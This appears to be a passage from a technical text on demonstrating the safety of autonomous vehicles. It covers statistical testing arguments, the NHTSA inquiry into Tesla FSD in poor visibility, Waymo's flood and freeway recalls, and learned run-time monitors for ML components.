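The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to that average.

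Waymo's own figures also vary by city and type of crash. It reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The reduction is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end collisions.

The more serious limitation for robustness is where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that they use only pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo says that its comparison excludes motorways and that its cities get little or no snow. The mileage is strong evidence about ordinary driving in those cities, but it is weak evidence about rare conditions, such as the flood water that led to a Waymo recall, and no evidence about snow.

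### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/p rule leaves out everything an engineer knew before the test, such as the results of simulations and robustness checks. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The engineer gives every possible failure probability a weight (together, these weights are called the prior) and updates the weights as results come in. But few engineers could justify an exact weight for every possible value.

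Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineer makes a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most ε", and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits it. To support a claim that the failure probability is at most p, where p is larger than ε, this prior puts all the engineer's confidence at exactly ε and all the doubt just above p. After n tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

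θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the confidence in ε before the tests. For p = 1 in 10,000 and ε = 1 in 100,000, the number of tests needed to reach 95% is:

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can thus eliminate most of the testing. The last row shows the danger in this: an engineer who starts at 95% needs no tests, so the claim depends entirely on the evidence behind the prior.

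Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem and obtained 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The lower figure assumes the engineer is already 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, an assumption few people would accept for a new car.

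The reduction in miles disappears if the car does badly. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods. A pessimistic prior can place the engineer's confidence on death rates so low that the observed deaths nearly rule them out, leaving mostly the engineer's doubt.

Dong and colleagues suggest that their estimate of λ could supply the prior evidence. If that estimate is too low, the prior will be too optimistic. An engineer who trusted the 0.49% from the toy problem would start out overconfident if the true rate were closer to the 1.80% error on test data.

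### When the model or its surroundings change

Both the 3/p rule and conservative Bayesian inference, in these basic forms, assume that the system and its use stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) states that the tests must use the version of the software that the claim is about. Retraining a model to correct one failure can introduce others, so 30,000 successful tests of the old version do not establish a failure probability for the new one.

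The mileage argument is almost impossible to apply strictly to a car, because a fleet driving five million miles a week would need more than a year without software updates to cover 275 million miles. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent releases account for a growing share of those miles, and that smaller groups would give less certain results. The pooled figure is a fair measure of the service's record so far, but a new release could be better or worse, so Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each one.

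In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong. Strigini, who helped develop the conservative method for cars, still finds the calculation useful as a best case. A claim that would need more evidence than anyone has, even if nothing changed, is certainly too strong. Strigini and Littlewood made a similar argument about airliners in 1993. By the 3/p rule, showing that accidents occur less than once in a billion hours would take three billion accident-free flight hours.

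Strigini's group has since extended the conservative method to allow for changes in a car or its use, but reports that strong claims are still hard to prove. It also reports that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

A change in the surroundings can be harder to notice than a software update. If the docking vehicle moves to a harbour where silt is ten times as common, its model stays the same, but its old test results no longer reflect its risk. Dong and colleagues propose continuously estimating the operational profile from the images the vehicle collects, with an alarm for sudden changes. This doesn't require labelled images, but the operator still needs some from the new harbour to measure how often the model is wrong there.

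## Tesla in glare and Waymo in flood water

An operator can estimate a failure probability only for conditions it knows about, and some conditions are discovered only when a system is in use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has published documents on two such cases. One concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system. Glare, fog or dust can obscure its cameras' view of the road. The other concerns Waymo's driverless taxis, one of which drove into flood water in April 2026.

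### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the agency's last investigative step before a decision. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation, and adds the 2025 and 2026 models. By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury.

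Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar. In mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone, and it developed a "degradation detection system" for them. This run-time monitor is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver, who then has to take over.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

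Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Those three might still have happened, and the analysis suggests that Tesla expected no difference in the other six. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency was concerned that the system might fail even with the update, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

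### Crashes missing from the count

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes involving FSD. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

NHTSA does not describe the limits in detail, but a search that relies on labels can miss the most important crashes. If a car adds the label "poor visibility" when its monitor detects a problem, a company that searches its records for that label will find the crashes in which the monitor worked and miss those in which it failed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, avoids this problem by defining relevant crashes to include those in which the car detected poor visibility, a later assessment identified it, or a customer alleged it. The definition also includes crashes in which FSD switched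 off during the last 15 seconds before impact.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars doesn't give a failure rate. The count may be too low, and it should be divided by the miles that FSD drove in glare, fog or dust rather than by the number of cars. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but those totals don't separate clear weather from fog.

People outside the agency have even less information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal crash records. The three crashes they describe did not necessarily happen in poor visibility.

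### The evidence NHTSA requested

In one of the 24 requests in its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, NHTSA wants physical measurements such as visibility range or fog density. A fog level like DeepCert's ε would have to be converted into such a measurement. If Tesla has no measurements or comparable tests, it has to explain how it expects performance to differ from that in ideal conditions, and why.

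Another request to Tesla is for the conditions that FSD recognises and continues to drive in, those that cause it to hand control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. The last group may be the hardest to list, because Tesla can only include the conditions it has already found.

NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. These times matter because a monitor can detect every dust cloud and still alert the driver too late to prevent a crash. In an example with invented numbers, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) enters a dust cloud 200 metres from a stationary queue. The system needs two seconds to recognise the problem and another second to alert the driver, who takes two seconds to react. By then the car has travelled 150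 metres. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², it needs 64 metres to stop and has only 50. An alert one second earlier would have left 80 metres, which is enough.

NHTSA asks how many of the monitor's training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, what threshold triggers an alert, and how many correct alerts, false alerts and misses the monitor produced. An engineer could use these figures to tell whether the monitor was trained on too few dusty scenes or had too high a threshold. The agency also asks about any changes since April 2023 that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased missed detections.

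A driver can also overlook a correct alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still notice the alert in time.

### Photon counting and the driver's duty

In April 2025 Tesla told investors it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates vision loss from glare. The name suggests the software works from the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could preserve faint differences in brightness that processing would remove, but no processing can recover light that a dust cloud has blocked. NHTSA has asked how the feature works, which cars have it, what Tesla's tests found, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

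Tesla's other argument is that the driver is responsible. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous". On this view, a driver who sees fog or low sun should be ready to take over, whether or not the car warns them.

NHTSA compares the footnote with 14 other public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. The agency also suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was in conditions it could not handle, or that they were supposed to intervene.

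Even an attentive driver needs a warning when glare impairs the camera. A driver with sunglasses and a sun visor may see the road well while the camera records mostly glare, and nothing outside the car would reveal the difference.

The investigation was still open in August 2026. NHTSA had not concluded that FSD is defective, and Tesla may have good answers to its requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and unnecessary braking. The answers on detection distance and the monitor's error counts were still due on 12 August.

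### A driverless car on a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Miami Herald reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that no one was injured.

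Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The defect is that the car may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane on a faster road, and Waymo estimates that all the recalled vehicles have it.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed the cars' "approved scope of operation", in effect their operational design domain (ODD). It used weather-related controls and new maps to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo owns every affected car, so it could apply the change to all of them that day, and none had to go to a workshop.

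This was an interim remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so. The company said at the time that it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to TTNews.

### Atlanta and San Francisco

The restrictions failed a month later, on 20 May, when heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta and several Waymo cars got stuck. The company said an unoccupied car had "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights, so at least one car had stopped in the flood rather than in front of it.

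The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) interviewed one of its videographers, Rachael Knudsen, whose Waymo got stuck three times on one trip. It first pulled into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then took the lane with deeper water under a bridge, while other cars were getting through in the next lane.

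Waymo told AJC that the streets had flooded before the authorities issued a flash-flood advisory, and that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. The timing explains why the restrictions did not keep the cars off the streets, and it shows the weakness of relying on forecasts. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

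Waymo then restricted its operations further by suspending service in some cities. It had halted service in four cities by 21 May, while San Antonio was also on pause, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. By 25 May, service was suspended in six cities.

During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (Campbell, 2026) describes several robotaxis causing traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo suspended its service there too. The Oak Street car behaved more safely than the one in San Antonio because it stayed out of the water. But a car that stops at every flood and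 cannot find another way round can hold up everyone else, including ambulances.

### Changing the model or the operating conditions

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system fails to detect when its cameras can't see. Engineers could look for this alleged fault by running the system's camera monitor on images with glare or dust. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the flood water but drove on. A similar test of its flood detector would have missed this problem, because the detector worked. Only a test of the whole car, including its response to a detection, would have revealed it.

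The Atlanta trip makes the contrast between Tesla and Waymo less clear. A car that enters water at normal speed has either failed to detect it or judged it shallow enough to cross. Waymo may therefore need better detection as well as a better response. However, this evidence comes from one passenger's account, and the recall concerns faster roads, so it may not cover some of the streets on the trip.

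A developer can reduce failures by changing the system so that it handles a condition better, or by changing the ODD so that it meets the condition less often. Suppose a fleet would meet 100 flooded roads a year and handle half of them wrongly. These numbers are invented:

| Remedy | Flooded roads met | Share handled wrongly | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Narrower ODD | 20 | 50% | 10 |
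| Better software | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The narrower ODD is quicker to introduce and leaves the driving software unchanged, so earlier tests of that software remain valid. But the 20 floods that the restriction misses will mostly be sudden ones, like those in Atlanta, and the software may handle these worse than the average flood. The bottom row may therefore be too optimistic.

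Tesla would find a restriction harder to apply. Its customers own the cars, and it promotes FSD as working wherever it is available. Excluding poor visibility from the ODD would also require the car to recognise it, which is the function under investigation. Some cases would be easier, because software can predict low sun from the time and the car's position and direction of travel, but it can't predict a cloud of dust.

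In May, Waymo stopped using freeways while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes software updates that improve recognition of these zones, give them higher priority than other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

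The problem persisted in November. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports two more recalls. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), they cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and were issued after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) notes that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had by then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The ban narrowed the ODD after Waymo had widened it again. The June update may have fixed the cases it was designed for but not others, since a closed lane is not always a construction zone.

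### Monitors that predict when a model is unreliable

A forecast cannot warn of a condition that develops within minutes, so the car has to detect it. SMIRK's monitor used a common approach, out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. But a model can get an unfamiliar input right, as with SMIRK's construction worker, and can also fail on familiar inputs.

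Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, instead trained a monitor to predict how well a model will perform. They used model 3B, the convolutional speed-sign classifier from the DeepCert experiments:

1. They added haze and blur to 4,110 test photographs, at five levels each. The 25 combinations gave 102,750 images.
2. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination.
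3. They labelled every image by the accuracy for its combination. Above 70%, the car may drive normally. Between 40% and 70%, it must limit its speed. Below 40%, it must stop or hand over to a person.
4. They trained a second network to predict this label from the image alone.

Once in use, the monitor works without being given the correct answers, which is essential because nobody labels road signs as the car passes them. It predicted the right label for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for always predicting "drive normally", the label for 15 of the 25 combinations.

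The test was fairly easy because Vardal and colleagues divided the images at random, so the monitor had usually trained on other versions of the same photograph, and always on the same levels of haze and blur. The result does not show how well the monitor would work on new signs, intermediate levels of haze or blur, or real fog. The researchers call the experiments initial and plan to study uneven haze, which is more realistic.

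A label also describes a condition rather than a single answer. In a combination where the classifier is 75% accurate, the monitor's correct output is "drive normally", even for the quarter of signs the classifier misreads. The experiment's thresholds are only examples, and a real car would need much stricter ones.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 1% of camera frames are too degraded to use, and a monitor flags 92% of those but also 8% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 frames, it flags 92 bad ones and 792 good ones, so only about one alarm in ten is correct. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore such a monitor or turn it off.

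They suggest waiting for several high-risk frames before giving a warning. If the monitor had to flag three frames in a row, about 94% of alarms would be correct, assuming that its errors were independent and that degraded frames come in long runs. The real improvement would be smaller, because errors on successive frames are not independent. Waiting also delays the warning, and in the dust-cloud example one second made the difference between stopping and crashing.

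The error counts NHTSA has requested from Tesla would be more useful evidence than this experiment, because they concern monitors in cars on the road. But they would cover only the kind of failure those monitors are designed to detect. A monitor trained on haze and blur would probably classify a sharp picture of a flooded road as normal.
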